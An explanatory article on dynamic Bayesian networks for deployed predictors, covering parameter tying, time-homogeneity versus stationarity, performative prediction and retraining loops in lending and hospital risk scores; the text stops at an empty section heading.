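# Stationarity and parameter tying in dynamic Bayesian networks of deployed predictors

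## Dynamic Bayesian networks of a deployed predictor, and what parameter tying means

A dynamic Bayesian network is a probability model for variables that change over time. The modeller divides time into periods, gives each period its own copy of the variables, and specifies how the variables depend on one another within a period and from one period to the next. Researchers use these networks to model machines, patients and genes, but the networks can also describe a predictor in use. For example, a bank scores loan applicants, sees who defaults, trains a new version of its model on the results, and uses that version to score the next applicants.

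Modellers usually assume that the variables follow the same rules in every period. They can then estimate one set of parameters and use it for all periods, which is called parameter tying. This assumption is risky for a deployed predictor. Borrowers may react to their credit scores, for example, and the economy also changes for reasons unrelated to the scores.

### From a Bayesian network to a dynamic one

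A Bayesian network consists of a graph and a set of probabilities. Each node of the graph is a random variable, and the arrows between nodes never form a loop. The variables with arrows into a node are its parents. For each variable the modeller supplies a conditional distribution given its parents, often as a table with one row for each combination of parent values. Given its parents, a variable is independent of everything that is not downstream of it, so the joint distribution of all $n$ variables is a product of small factors:

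$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(x_i\mid \mathrm{pa}(x_i)).$$

For a loan applicant with finances $X$, predicted risk $\hat Y$ and repayment outcome $Y$, the product is $P(x)\,P(\hat y\mid x)\,P(y\mid x,\hat y)$.

*Identifiability and Transportability in Dynamic Causal Networks* (Blondel, Arias and Gavaldà, 2016) points out that the arrows in ordinary Bayesian networks, static or dynamic, describe association and need not mean causation. Such networks don't show what would happen if someone set a variable to a particular value. Deploying a different predictor is an intervention of this kind, so the arrows in the network below run from direct causes to effects. Each factor is then a mechanism, which is the conditional distribution of a variable given its direct causes.

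The dynamic version, which *Relational Dynamic Bayesian Networks* (2011) credits to Dean and Kanazawa in 1989, adds time. Friedman, Murphy and Russell (2013), in *Learning the Structure of Dynamic Probabilistic Networks*, build it on two assumptions. The first is the Markov assumption: the next period depends on the past only through the present period. The second is that the transition from one period to the next has the same probabilities at every $t$. Two small networks then suffice. A starting network $B_0$ describes the first period, and a transition network $B_\rightarrow$ describes how any period follows from the one before. To reason about a stretch of time, the modeller "unrolls" the model, laying down $B_0$ once and then copying $B_\rightarrow$, with its arrows and its conditional distributions, for each later period. Each copy is a time slice. Number the slices from 1, and let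 $v_t$ stand for the values of all the variables in slice $t$. The probability of a whole history is then the starting network's probability for the first slice, times one transition probability for each later slice:

$$P(v_1,\dots,v_T)=B_0(v_1)\,\prod_{t=2}^{T}B_\rightarrow(v_t\mid v_{t-1}).$$

To see what the copying amounts to, write $\phi_i$ for the numbers in the conditional distribution of variable $i$. With tied parameters the transition part of the product is

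$$\prod_{t=2}^{T}\prod_{i}P(x_{i,t}\mid \mathrm{pa}(x_{i,t});\,\phi_i),$$

and with untied parameters it is

$$\prod_{t=2}^{T}\prod_{i}P(x_{i,t}\mid \mathrm{pa}(x_{i,t});\,\phi_{i,t}).$$

The two models can have the same graph. They differ in one subscript, which gives every slice its own numbers.

Modellers choose whether to tie parameters separately for each variable. The Bayes Net Toolbox's *Dynamic Bayesian Networks (DBNs)*, a manual page for modelling software, gives the example of a hidden Markov model, which has one hidden state and one observation per slice. By default the software keeps four distributions: one for the first state, one for the first observation, one for all later states and one for all later observations. By convention, the observation depends on the state in the same way in every slice, so the user puts the two observation distributions in one class, leaving three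 distributions. The first state keeps its own distribution because it has no predecessor. The manual also remarks that "temporal" would have been a better name than "dynamic", since the model normally stays the same while the system it describes changes.

### The network of a deployed predictor

From here on, a time slice is one period during which one version of the predictor is in use. Slice $t$ contains the features $X_t$ of the people scored, the parameters $\theta_t$ of the current version, the prediction $\hat Y_t=f(X_t;\theta_t)$, and the outcome $Y_t$. Arrows run from $X_t$ and $\theta_t$ to the prediction, and from $X_t$ and $\hat Y_t$ to the outcome. The arrow from prediction to outcome is included because predictions can affect outcomes. For example, a high risk score brings a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*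 (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) studies this part of the graph on its own, with features that do not respond to the predictor. Applicants sometimes do respond, for instance by changing their payment patterns, so the full network also has an arrow from $\theta_t$ to $X_t$.

One further step links the slices. At the end of slice $t$ the institution trains on the features and outcomes it has just recorded and obtains $\theta_{t+1}$. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, write the idealised step, with unlimited data, as

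$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(X_t,Y_t)}\big[\ell(X_t,Y_t;\theta)\big],$$

where $\ell$ is a loss such as squared error and the expectation runs over the population as it is while $\theta_t$ is in use. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, describes the resulting loop between model and data as one that real-world learning systems cannot avoid. A hospital that retrains a risk score on its own patients is in the same loop.

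The network has three mechanisms that someone must either tie or leave free.

| Mechanism | Distribution | What tying it assumes, for the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Features | $P(X_t\mid\theta_t)$ | The same version of the model would meet the same mix of applicants in any period |
| Outcome | $P(Y_t\mid X_t,\hat Y_t)$ | Given finances and a given score go with the same default risk in every period |
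| Retraining | $P(\theta_{t+1}\mid \text{records of slice } t)$ | The bank keeps its training procedure |

The prediction itself needs no row, because $f$ is a function that the institution wrote. With $n$ people per slice, the joint distribution of the whole history is

$$P(\theta_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\prod_{j=1}^{n}P(x_t^j\mid\theta_t;\phi^X_t)\,P(y_t^j\mid x_t^j,\hat y_t^j;\phi^Y_t)\Big]\,P(\theta_{t+1}\mid\text{records}_t;\phi^R_t).$$

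Tying the outcome mechanism means replacing $\phi^Y_t$ with a single $\phi^Y$ for all slices. Each of the other two mechanisms can still be tied or left untied. For example, a bank that switched to a new learning algorithm in the sixth slice has to untie the retraining mechanism there, but it may still have good reason to keep one outcome mechanism throughout.

The word "parameter" has two uses here. The predictor's parameters $\theta_t$ are a variable in the network, with a node in each slice, and retraining is meant to change them. Tying applies to the $\phi$'s, the numbers inside the mechanisms, so a network can be fully tied even if the predictor changes in every slice.

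### The same rules can produce a changing distribution

Time-homogeneity means that a mechanism is the same in every slice, while stationarity means that a distribution is, and neither property implies the other.

Butler, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *One Thing Leads to Another*, separate time-homogeneity from stationarity with a random walk, $Y_t=Y_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t$, where each $\varepsilon_t$ is a fresh draw from a normal distribution with variance 1. Every step follows the same rule of adding noise to the last value. But if the walk starts at zero, its variance after $t$ steps is $t$, so its distribution widens with each slice. Blondel and colleagues use the example of the planets, whose positions around the Sun change from day to day while the laws governing their motion stay the same. If someone pushed the Earth off its course for a while, its motion would follow the same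 laws again as soon as the pushing stopped. A changing gravitational constant, by contrast, would break time-homogeneity.

A deployed predictor can behave like the planets. Perdomo and colleagues give a small example that fits the running network. A feature $X$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal chance, the predictor outputs $\hat Y=\tfrac12+\theta X$, and the outcome is 1 with probability $\tfrac12+\mu X+\varepsilon\theta X$. Since $\theta X=\hat Y-\tfrac12$, the outcome mechanism is

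$$P(Y=1\mid x,\hat y)=\tfrac12+\mu x+\varepsilon\,(\hat y-\tfrac12),$$

with two fixed numbers: $\mu$ for the feature's own effect and $\varepsilon$ for the prediction's. Retraining with squared error gives $\theta_{t+1}=\mu+\varepsilon\theta_t$. Take $\mu=0.2$ and $\varepsilon=0.25$, and let the first version be $\theta_1=0.2$, which is what training would yield before any predictor was in use. The later versions are 0.25, 0.2625 and so on, approaching $\mu/(1-\varepsilon)\approx0.267$. If $Y=1$ means default, the default rate among people with $X=1$ is 75% in the first slice, 76.25% in the second and 76.56% in the third, and it settles near 76.67%. All three mechanisms were constant the whole time. An analyst who saw the default rate rise and concluded that borrowers had come to follow different rules would be wrong.

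Conversely, a constant rate doesn't show that the mechanism behind it is constant. Suppose half of a bank's customers are in arrears in the first month, and each customer's status carries over to the next month with probability 0.9 during the first year and 0.5 during the second. Half of the customers are then in arrears in every month, so a chart of the monthly rate is flat even though the mechanism has changed.

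The distinction is easy to miss because the field uses "stationary" in both senses. Friedman and colleagues call a process "stationary" when its transition probabilities do not depend on $t$, but a footnote in the same paper uses "stationary distribution" for a distribution that does not change over time. *Relational Dynamic Bayesian Networks* also uses "stationary" for identical transition models. Boyen, Friedman and Koller (2013), in *Discovering the Hidden Structure of Complex Dynamic Systems*, write "stationary (or time-invariant)", and Butler and colleagues prefer "causal stationarity". Apart from the footnote, all of these terms mean time-homogeneous. In a paper on dynamic Bayesian networks, "we assume stationarity" therefore normally means that the transition probabilities are fixed, and the data can still trend.

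### The distribution map

Researchers on performative prediction, the study of predictors that influence what they predict, fold the two population mechanisms into one object. Perdomo and colleagues introduced it, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, define it as a function

$$\mathcal D:\Theta\to\Delta(\mathcal X\times\mathcal Y)$$

that assigns to each possible setting $\theta$ of the predictor the joint distribution of features and outcomes that results from deploying it. This is the distribution map. In the running network it equals

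$$\mathcal D(\theta)(x,y)=P(x\mid\theta)\;P\big(y\mid x,\ \hat y=f(x;\theta)\big).$$

Perdomo and colleagues also interpret $\mathcal D(\theta)$ causally, as the distribution that would arise if someone set the predictor's parameters to $\theta$ by hand. This intervention removes the arrow from retraining into $\theta_t$ and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged.

The map has no subscript $t$. Perdomo and colleagues state explicitly that deploying the same model at two different times must produce the same distribution, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the map "stateless" for this reason. In the network, this means assuming both that the feature and outcome mechanisms are the same in every slice and that nothing about the population carries over from one slice to the next except through $\theta$.

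Later authors have dropped one or the other. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, describe a transition map $\mathrm{Tr}(\theta,Q)$, due to Brown and colleagues, which takes both the deployed model and the previous distribution $Q$ and returns the next distribution. Here the population has memory, but the rule for updating it is still the same in every slice, so the model remains time-homogeneous. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, let the map itself change:

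$$\mathcal D_t(\theta)=(1-\alpha_t)\,\mathcal D(\theta)+\alpha_t P_t.$$

$P_t$ is a distribution that the predictor does not affect, and $\alpha_t$, between 0 and 1, is its weight in slice $t$. If $\alpha_t=0$ in every slice, this reduces to the fixed map.

The choice affects where retraining can end up. Perdomo and colleagues proved that, with a fixed map, retraining converges to a stable version, one that is already optimal for the data it produces, if the loss is well behaved and the population reacts mildly enough to changes in $\theta$. From then on the distribution is stationary as well. Under Lee and Zrnic's map, the stable version can differ in every slice, so they measure how closely retraining follows it.

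Little direct evidence exists on how often a fixed map is realistic. Kehrenberg and colleagues, surveying the field in early 2026, knew of no dataset collected by deploying a series of models and recording the distribution each produced. Researchers instead experiment with invented maps, or add a reaction of their own design to real static data.

### Why modellers tie, and what more data cannot settle

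Scutari (2019), in *Bayesian Network Models for Incomplete and Dynamic Data*, attributes the constant parameters of most dynamic networks to computational and statistical simplicity, and notes that the networks' construction doesn't require them. The statistical gain comes from pooling data across time slices. Boyen and colleagues show that under tying, the estimates depend only on counts summed over all slices. The best estimate of a conditional probability is the number of times the value occurred together with a given combination of parent values, divided by the number of times that combination occurred. A bank with twelve quarterly versions and 5,000 applicants per quarter thus estimates one outcome mechanism from 60,000 cases. Without tying, it estimates twelve mechanisms from 5,000 cases each. However, the summed counts hide any difference between slices. If applicants of a certain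 kind defaulted at 10% in the first six quarters and at 30% in the last six, with equal numbers in each period, the pooled estimate is 20%, which doesn't match the rate in any quarter.

Tying also makes the future computable from the past. Blondel and colleagues collect the transition probabilities of slice $t$ in a matrix $T_t$. The distribution $k$ slices ahead is then

$$P(V_{t+k})=\Big(\prod_{i=t}^{t+k-1}T_i\Big)P(V_t),$$

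which calls for matrices that describe transitions nobody has observed yet. If all the matrices equal one matrix $T$, the product becomes $T^k$, and past data are enough to estimate it. An untied model needs some further assumption about how its parameters will move before it can forecast anything.

Parameter tying also appears in an argument about AI safety. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes an AI system that estimates probabilities without pursuing goals and is meant to forecast the effects of its own published predictions. The paper requires every future variable to share its causal mechanism with some past variable, so that past data constrain what the system believes about the future. Its example is the laws of physics. The assumption is hard to dispute for those laws, but it does not carry over to a bank's outcome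 mechanism, which conditions on a handful of recorded features. Unrecorded causes of default, such as rents or job security, can change while the laws of physics stay the same, and the default risk for given features and score changes with them.

Even where tying is right, a large pooled dataset may not be enough to determine the mechanism. A quantity is identifiable if the distribution of the observed data, together with the stated assumptions, determines it uniquely. This definition assumes unlimited data, so if a quantity is not identifiable, the bank cannot determine it by recording more applicants. Blondel and colleagues give algorithms that decide whether the effects of interventions in dynamic causal networks are identifiable.

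For a deployed predictor, the usual obstacle is that the data lack overlap, which requires people with the same features to receive different predictions. A single deterministic version gives everyone with features $x$ the same prediction $f(x;\theta)$, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that the outcome mechanism is then not identifiable without further assumptions about its form. In the example with $\mu=0.2$ and $\varepsilon=0.25$, the default rates in the first slice are 75% and 25% for the two kinds of people. A model with $\mu=0.25$ and $\varepsilon=0$, in which predictions have no effect, yields the same rates. The two models imply different default rates only under a different predictor. With $\theta=0.8$, the first implies a rate of 90% among people with $X=1$, while the second still implies 75%.

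## Deciding which relation can be copied from one slice to the next

An analyst training a risk model often has only features and outcomes, from which they can estimate $P(Y_t\mid X_t)$. The easiest way to pool several slices is to assume that this relation is the same in all of them. If predictions affect outcomes, that assumption usually fails, even when every mechanism in the network is constant.

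### The predictor is part of the relation between features and outcomes

The observed relation is an average of the outcome mechanism over the predictions that people receive. With a subscript added for the slice, the formula of Mendler-Dünner and colleagues is

$$P_t(y\mid x)=\int P(y\mid x,\hat y)\,P(\hat y\mid x;\theta_t)\,d\hat y .$$

The first factor under the integral is the outcome mechanism, which has no subscript because it is the same in every slice. The second factor is the predictor in use. With a deterministic predictor, the integral reduces to

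$$P_t(y\mid x)=P\big(y\mid x,\ \hat y=f(x;\theta_t)\big).$$

The left-hand side is the reduced-form relation, meaning the observed relation between features and outcome, including the current predictor's effects. If the outcome responds to predictions, this relation changes at a given $x$ whenever a new version of the predictor makes a different prediction there. This is why the default rate in the earlier lending example rose from 75% to 76.25% even though the mechanisms stayed constant.

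Kirev, Baltadzhiev and Konstantinov (2025), in *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity*, give an example with yes-or-no predictions. A classifier tells patients whether their disease will progress, and a pessimistic prognosis causes stress that makes progression more likely. If the original probability is $p$, it becomes $(1-a)p+a$ after a pessimistic prognosis and stays at $p$ after an optimistic one. If $p=0.4$ and $a=0.1$, patients with the same features progress at a rate of 46% under a version of the classifier that gives them a pessimistic prognosis and 40% under a version that gives them an optimistic one. The constant $a$ is the same under both versions.

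*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) contrasts a hospital model whose predictions help prevent the predicted outcome with one whose predictions can help cause it. A high predicted risk of readmission triggers follow-up care, which prevents some readmissions. A high predicted risk of death can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, after which the patient dies. Both models change the relation between features and outcome, which the paper classes as a kind of concept drift, but in a causal network neither case requires any mechanism to change.

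The first choice is therefore to make the prediction a parent of the outcome and tie $P(Y\mid X,\hat Y)$ instead of $P(Y\mid X)$. This suits outcome performativity, which *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) defines as the outcome depending causally on both a person's features and the prediction that person receives. For yes-or-no predictions and outcomes, Kehrenberg and colleagues represent this conditional distribution by two probabilities of the outcome for each $x$, one after a negative prediction and the other after a positive prediction. A new version of the predictor changes which probability applies to some people but leaves both probabilities unchanged. Estimating both requires overlap in the data.

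### What the larger mechanism is made of

Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, split the outcome mechanism for a medical risk score into parts. They call a time slice an "epoch" and number epochs from 0 because nobody uses a score in the first one. In each later epoch, the hospital records each patient's covariates and computes the score, staff act on it, and then the outcome occurs. The recorded covariates consist of $x^s$, which staff can't change, and $x^a$, which they can. Latent covariates, $x^\ell$, affect the outcome and may respond to treatment, but the score doesn't use them.

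The model has three components:

- $\mu_e$ is the distribution of covariates among patients at the start of epoch $e$.
- $g_e$ is the intervention. It has two parts, $g^a_e(\rho,x^a)$ and $g^\ell_e(\rho,x^\ell)$, which give the covariates after staff have responded to a score of $\rho$.
- $f_e(x^s,x^a,x^\ell)$ is the probability of the bad outcome, given the covariates as they are after the intervention.

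Liley and colleagues illustrate this with a score that predicts emergency hospital admission. Age belongs to $x^s$, current medication to $x^a$ and blood pressure to $x^\ell$. Doctors receive the scores in January and may respond, for example by lowering a drug dose. Admissions occur from February to November, and analysts train the next version in December.

The central assumption is that $f$, $g$ and $\mu$ stay fixed across epochs. Liley and colleagues also assume that each epoch has a new sample of patients and that analysts train only on the latest epoch. The results below further assume that the analysts estimate risks without error.

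Now fix a patient's recorded covariates $x=(x^s,x^a)$ and treat the risk as a function of the score $z$ that staff see:

$$h_x(z)=\mathbb E_{X^\ell}\big[f\big(x^s,\,g^a(z,x^a),\,g^\ell(z,X^\ell)\big)\big].$$

This is the outcome mechanism $P(Y=1\mid x,\hat y=z)$ in different notation. To tie it, a modeller needs constant $f$ and $g$, and a constant distribution of latent covariates among patients with the same recorded covariates. This requirement is weaker than fixing all of $\mu$, because the mix of ages and prescriptions can change from year to year without affecting the mechanism.

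### Retraining can settle or oscillate

In epoch 0 the analysts estimate the risk without any intervention, $\rho_0(x)=\mathbb E_{X^\ell}[f(x^s,x^a,X^\ell)]$. In every later epoch, staff act on the previous epoch's score, and the analysts estimate the risk that results:

$$\rho_e(x)=h_x\big(\rho_{e-1}(x)\big).$$

The function $h_x$ has no epoch subscript. Only its argument changes.

Liley and colleagues assume that higher scores lead to larger interventions and that larger interventions lower the risk, so $h_x$ slopes downward. A continuous downward-sloping function from $[0,1]$ to $[0,1]$ has exactly one fixed point, a score $z_0$ with $h_x(z_0)=z_0$. At $z_0$ the prediction is correct after staff have acted on it. Applying $h_x$ twice gives an upward-sloping function, so the sequence of every second score moves in one direction and converges. The full sequence therefore either converges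 to $z_0$ or approaches a cycle that alternates between two values.

Their Theorem 1 gives conditions for each. If the slope of $h_x$ at $z_0$ is steeper than $-1$, the scores never converge unless they start exactly at $z_0$. (The theorem includes a slope of exactly $-1$, but some curved functions with that slope do converge, very slowly.) For convergence, the theorem has a sufficient condition, which must hold throughout an interval of scores that $h_x$ maps into itself. With one changeable covariate and no latent ones, the condition is

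$$\left|\frac{\partial g^a}{\partial\rho}\right|\cdot\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x^a}\right|\le c<1 .$$

The first factor is how strongly staff respond to a change in the score, and the second is how much the risk changes when the covariate changes. With many covariates, the condition becomes $\sqrt{k_1k_3}+\sqrt{k_2k_4}<1$. Here $k_1$ and $k_2$ bound the sums of the squared staff responses for the actionable and latent covariates, respectively, and $k_3$ and $k_4$ bound the corresponding sums for the risk. Under either condition, each retraining shrinks the gap between successive scores by at least a fixed proportion.

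Even modest interventions can make the scores oscillate. In one of Liley and colleagues' examples, staff lower the covariate by $\log(1+\rho)$, which is never more than 0.7, but the risk is a steep logistic function of the covariate. For a patient with both covariates at zero, a score of $z$ is followed by $h(z)=1/(1+(1+z)^8)$. The scores start at 0.50, 0.04, 0.43 and 0.06, and eventually alternate between about 0.33 and 0.09.

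If predictions are self-fulfilling, as in lending, $h_x$ slopes upward and the theorem doesn't apply. Successive scores for a given $x$ then move in one direction, as the default rates did in the earlier example.

### A changing risk with constant parameters

To keep the arithmetic easy, suppose a patient's risk is the linear function $0.6-k\times(\text{the score in use})$, where having no score counts as a score of zero.

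| Epoch | Score in use, $k=0.5$ | Observed risk, $k=0.5$ | Score in use, $k=1$ | Observed risk, $k=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.60 | none | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.375 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.375 | 0.4125 | 0 | 0.60 |

For $k=0.5$ the risk approaches $0.6/1.5=0.40$, and each step halves the remaining distance. For $k=1$ it alternates between 0.6 and 0 forever.

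The numbers 0.6 and $k$ never change, but an analyst who models only $P(Y\mid X)$ sees the risk halve in one year and rise by half in the next, and would reasonably report drift. Liley and colleagues describe the same mistake in naive retraining, which treats errors caused by the intervention as drift in the underlying system. An analyst who also has the scores can plot risk against score and see that, for $k=0.5$, the points $(0.60, 0.30)$, $(0.30, 0.45)$ and $(0.45, 0.375)$ lie on one line. If the mechanism is tied, two epochs with different scores are enough to find both constants, and a third provides a check.

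Training on all past epochs together, a case Liley and colleagues leave open, can produce a correct forecast without revealing the risk for untreated patients. In the $k=1$ example, with equal numbers of patients per epoch, the pooled estimate after epoch 1 is 0.30. The hospital deploys that score, observes a risk of 0.30, and sees no reason to change it, but the analyst still doesn't know that untreated patients have a risk of 0.60.

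The same gap remains whenever retraining converges. A score of 0.40 is correct for patients whose doctors see it and act on it, but someone who mistakes it for the untreated risk may conclude that the treatment is unnecessary. Liley and colleagues compare this to influenza vaccination. Once most people are vaccinated, the disease looks rare, and a naive reader of the new data might conclude that vaccination can stop.

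Leaving out the score can also make a better model look worse. In a simulation by Liley and colleagues, the log-odds of the outcome without intervention are $x^s+x^a$. A crude first score with only two values has an average error of 0.124. A logistic regression, which has the right form for this risk, would have an average error of 0.056 if nobody intervened, but its error is 0.197 once staff act on the crude score. The interventions create a jump in risk where the crude score switches value, which a smooth function of $x^s$ and $x^a$ can't fit. Adding the score in use, $\rho$, as an input would solve this, because the intervention makes the log-odds $x^s+x^a+3-6\rho$, which is linear in all three inputs.

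### What it costs to copy the reduced form anyway

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues bound the damage from using the reduced form after the predictor has changed. Their Proposition 1 assumes that the outcome is $g_1(X)+\alpha\hat Y$, where $g_1$ is the direct effect of the features and $\alpha$ is the strength of the performative effect. An analyst learns the best possible model of $Y$ from $X$ while a deterministic predictor $f_{\text{old}}$ is in use. The institution then switches to $f_{\text{new}}$. The increase $\Delta R$ in the model's expected loss satisfies

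$$\frac{m}{2}\,\alpha^2 d^2\ \le\ \Delta R\ \le\ \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\alpha^2 d^2,\qquad d^2=\mathbb E_X\big[(f_{\text{old}}(X)-f_{\text{new}}(X))^2\big].$$

The loss rises because the analyst has learned $g_1(x)+\alpha f_{\text{old}}(x)$, while outcomes now follow $g_1(x)+\alpha f_{\text{new}}(x)$, so the model is off by $\alpha$ times the change in prediction. The factor $d^2$ is the mean square of that change over the population. The constants $m$ and $\gamma$ are the least and greatest curvature the loss function can have, and they convert a gap in the outcome into a loss. For squared error both equal 2, so the two bounds coincide and the loss rises by exactly $\alpha^2d^2$.

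The $k=0.5$ table shows the same gap, with $\alpha=-0.5$ (squaring removes the sign). A model trained in epoch 0 predicts a risk of 0.60 for epoch 1. The score in use has risen from zero to 0.60, so the prediction is too high by $0.5\times0.60=0.30$, and the observed risk is 0.30.

More data doesn't reduce this error, because the proposition already assumes the best possible model. The error is smaller when the model's updates are small. If $\alpha=0.25$ and a new version changes a bank's scores by a root mean square of 4 percentage points, copying the reduced form adds an error of 1 percentage point to the predicted risks, which many banks could tolerate. The error vanishes when retraining has converged and successive versions make the same predictions. A modeller can then tie $P(Y\mid X)$ for as long as those predictions stay the same, but not after a substantially different model replaces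 the current one.

### Using the action instead of the score

Variables other than the prediction can also make the relation constant. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a general criterion based on d-separation, a graphical test for whether a set of variables blocks every path along which information could pass between two nodes. If the modeller assumes only the causal graph, the relation between a variable $A$ and the outcome is guaranteed not to change with the forecast exactly when $A$ d-separates the forecast from the outcome. In the network of a deployed predictor, $X_t$ and $\hat Y_t$ together d-separate $\theta_t$ from $Y_t$, which is why $P(Y\mid X,\hat Y)$ can be tied across slices.

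Conditioning on the action that people take in response to the forecast can also give a relation that can be copied from one slice to the next. Boeken and colleagues use a stylised epidemic in which policymakers impose social distancing if the forecast probability of many infections is above one half, and distancing always prevents them. Any single forecast is then wrong, because one above one half leads to distancing, which prevents the infections, and a lower one lets them happen. But the conditional forecasts of many infections without distancing and few with it are both correct.

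For the bank, the action is the interest rate. Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest that predicting default given the interest rate could remove this kind of performative effect. Conditioning on the rate would also protect the model from changes in pricing. If the bank lowers the rate it charges at a given score, $P(Y\mid X,\hat Y)$ changes, but the probability of default given finances and the interest rate need not. Boeken and colleagues prove that retraining on such a relation gives a correct and stable forecast after one step, provided that every action keeps a positive probability. Scores trained on the reduced form can instead oscillate indefinitely.

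This approach requires the prediction to affect the outcome only through the action. If a patient sees a high score and becomes anxious, part of the effect bypasses the treatment. The action and the outcome must also share no unrecorded cause. A loan officer who raises the rate after a bad impression in an interview can violate this requirement, because the impression may also help predict default. Boeken and colleagues acknowledge that the separation may be hard to justify in practice.

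| Relation to copy | What has to stay the same |
|---|---|
| $P(Y\mid X)$ | The prediction at each $x$, the response to a given prediction, and the risk under a given action |
| $P(Y\mid X,\hat Y)$ | The response to a given prediction, and the risk under a given action |
| $P(Y\mid X,A)$ | The risk under a given action, if the action carries the whole effect and shares no unrecorded cause with the outcome |

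### When adding the prediction does not work

The analyst may find that nobody logged the predictions. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that benchmark datasets rarely include them, and they urge institutions to record information about the deployed model along with features and outcomes. A bank that kept every version of a deterministic model and its exact inputs can recompute the predictions. Without either logged predictions or the records needed to recompute them, the analyst has only the reduced form.

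Staff may also respond to something other than the score, such as a patient's rank. A school district might predict each student's chance of graduating and give extra support to those at high risk. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that a student's outcome depends only on their own score as long as support for one student doesn't reduce support for another. If the district can help only the 50 students at highest risk, a student with a score of 70% may get help one year but not the next, depending on everyone else's scores. In that case, rank or the help itself is a better parent than the score.

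Finally, the response to a given score can change. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) gives the example of a patient with a predicted risk of 12%, who receives treatment while the threshold is 10% but not after it rises to 15%. If treatment halves the risk, the outcome probability for the same features and score doubles when the threshold rises. In Liley and colleagues' notation, $g$ has changed while $f$ has not. Because the hospital knows its threshold, the modeller can add it as another parent of the outcome and keep the enlarged mechanism tied across slices. A gradual loss of trust in the score is harder to handle because nobody records when it happens.

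Sometimes a changing response has constant parts. Liley and colleagues consider a scheme in which staff act on the first score, then on the second, and so on, adding one round of intervention per epoch. The outcome for a given latest score changes from epoch to epoch because more rounds have come before it. But each round uses the same function $g$, so a modeller who includes all the scores as parents can still copy $g$.

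### Effects of the rule as a whole

So far we have assumed that the predictor affects people only through their own predictions. The outcome is then independent of $\theta_t$ given $X_t$ and $\hat Y_t$, so two versions of the predictor that give a person the same score have the same effect on that person. Some effects depend on the prediction rule as a whole, and in those cases $\theta_t$, or some summary of it, must also be a parent of the outcome.

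In car navigation, a driver's travel time depends on the routes that the system recommended to other drivers, so Kehrenberg and colleagues do not count navigation as straightforward outcome performativity. Kirev and colleagues, however, model traffic with a fixed response to individual predictions. They take the road as the unit, so that labeling a road "busy" reduces traffic on that road. This is more plausible than treating each driver separately, but drivers who avoid one road take other roads, so a road's traffic also depends on the labels of nearby roads.

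Mendler-Dünner and colleagues express the difference as

$$\mathbb E[Y_i\mid X_i=x,\ \mathrm{do}(f=f_{\text{new}})]\ \neq\ \mathbb E[Y_i\mid X_i=x,\ \mathrm{do}(\hat Y_i=f_{\text{new}}(x))],$$

where "do" means that someone sets the quantity by intervention. The left side replaces the predictor for everyone, and the right side changes one person's prediction. In their example, an outcome responds to the person's own prediction with strength $\alpha$ and to the average prediction among the person's neighbours with strength $\beta$. If $\alpha=0.25$ and $\beta=0.10$, raising one person's predicted risk by 10 points raises that person's outcome by 2.5 points. Raising everyone's by 10 points raises it by 3.5.

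Tying $P(Y\mid X,\hat Y)$ can still work here. If neighbours always receive the same prediction, regressing the outcome on a person's features and own prediction estimates $\alpha+\beta$, which is the effect of changing the prediction for everyone, as replacing the whole predictor does. An experiment that changes one person's score at a time would estimate only $\alpha$, and so understate the effect of a new version. The regression estimate applies only to versions that also give neighbours matching predictions.

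A published rule can also change the features before anyone receives a prediction. In Fybish and Susnjak's example, a triage system alters which patients come to a hospital, while the relation between their symptoms and their conditions stays the same. The network's arrow from $\theta_t$ to $X_t$ already represents this change, so the outcome mechanism can remain tied. In the standard model of strategic classification, which Kehrenberg and colleagues set out, applicants instead game the rule by changing their features to get a better decision, but keep the outcome they would have had anyway. An applicant who moves money between accounts to look solvent is as likely to default as before. The group of people with features $x$ therefore differs under each published rule, so the outcome given $X_t$ and $\hat Y_t$ also depends on $\theta_t$.

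Making all of $\theta_t$ a parent requires data from many slices, because everyone in a slice faces the same version. Twelve quarterly versions provide only twelve values of $\theta_t$, even if the bank scores 5,000 applicants each quarter. Using a summary of $\theta_t$ is often more realistic too. Kehrenberg and colleagues cite Izzo and co-authors' argument that few populations consist mostly of data scientists, so people are more likely to react to a few simple features of a model's behaviour than to its exact parameters. For a bank, the parent could be the published approval threshold, or the weight that applicants believe the bank puts on credit-card debt.

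## How drift, delay and strategic adaptation change a population mechanism

Making the prediction a parent of the outcome removes one reason for a relation to change between slices. Others include exogenous drift, such as a rise in unemployment that would happen whatever the bank did, and delayed response, where borrowers take several quarters to react to a new version of the model. There is also strategic adaptation, where borrowers, or the people who process their applications, change what the model sees to get a better decision. In each case, adding another variable can make the mechanism constant again, if someone has measured that variable.

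| Source of change | Mechanism that moves | What to add | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exogenous drift | Features or outcome | The outside cause, such as unemployment | The cause, in every slice |
| Delayed response | Usually features | The previous state of the population, or earlier versions of the predictor | The same people over time, or a log of past versions |
| Strategic adaptation | Features, and therefore also the outcome given features | People's features before they adapt, the cost and reward of adapting, and what they know about the rule | Behaviour when nothing depends on it, and how it responds to rewards |

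### Exogenous drift

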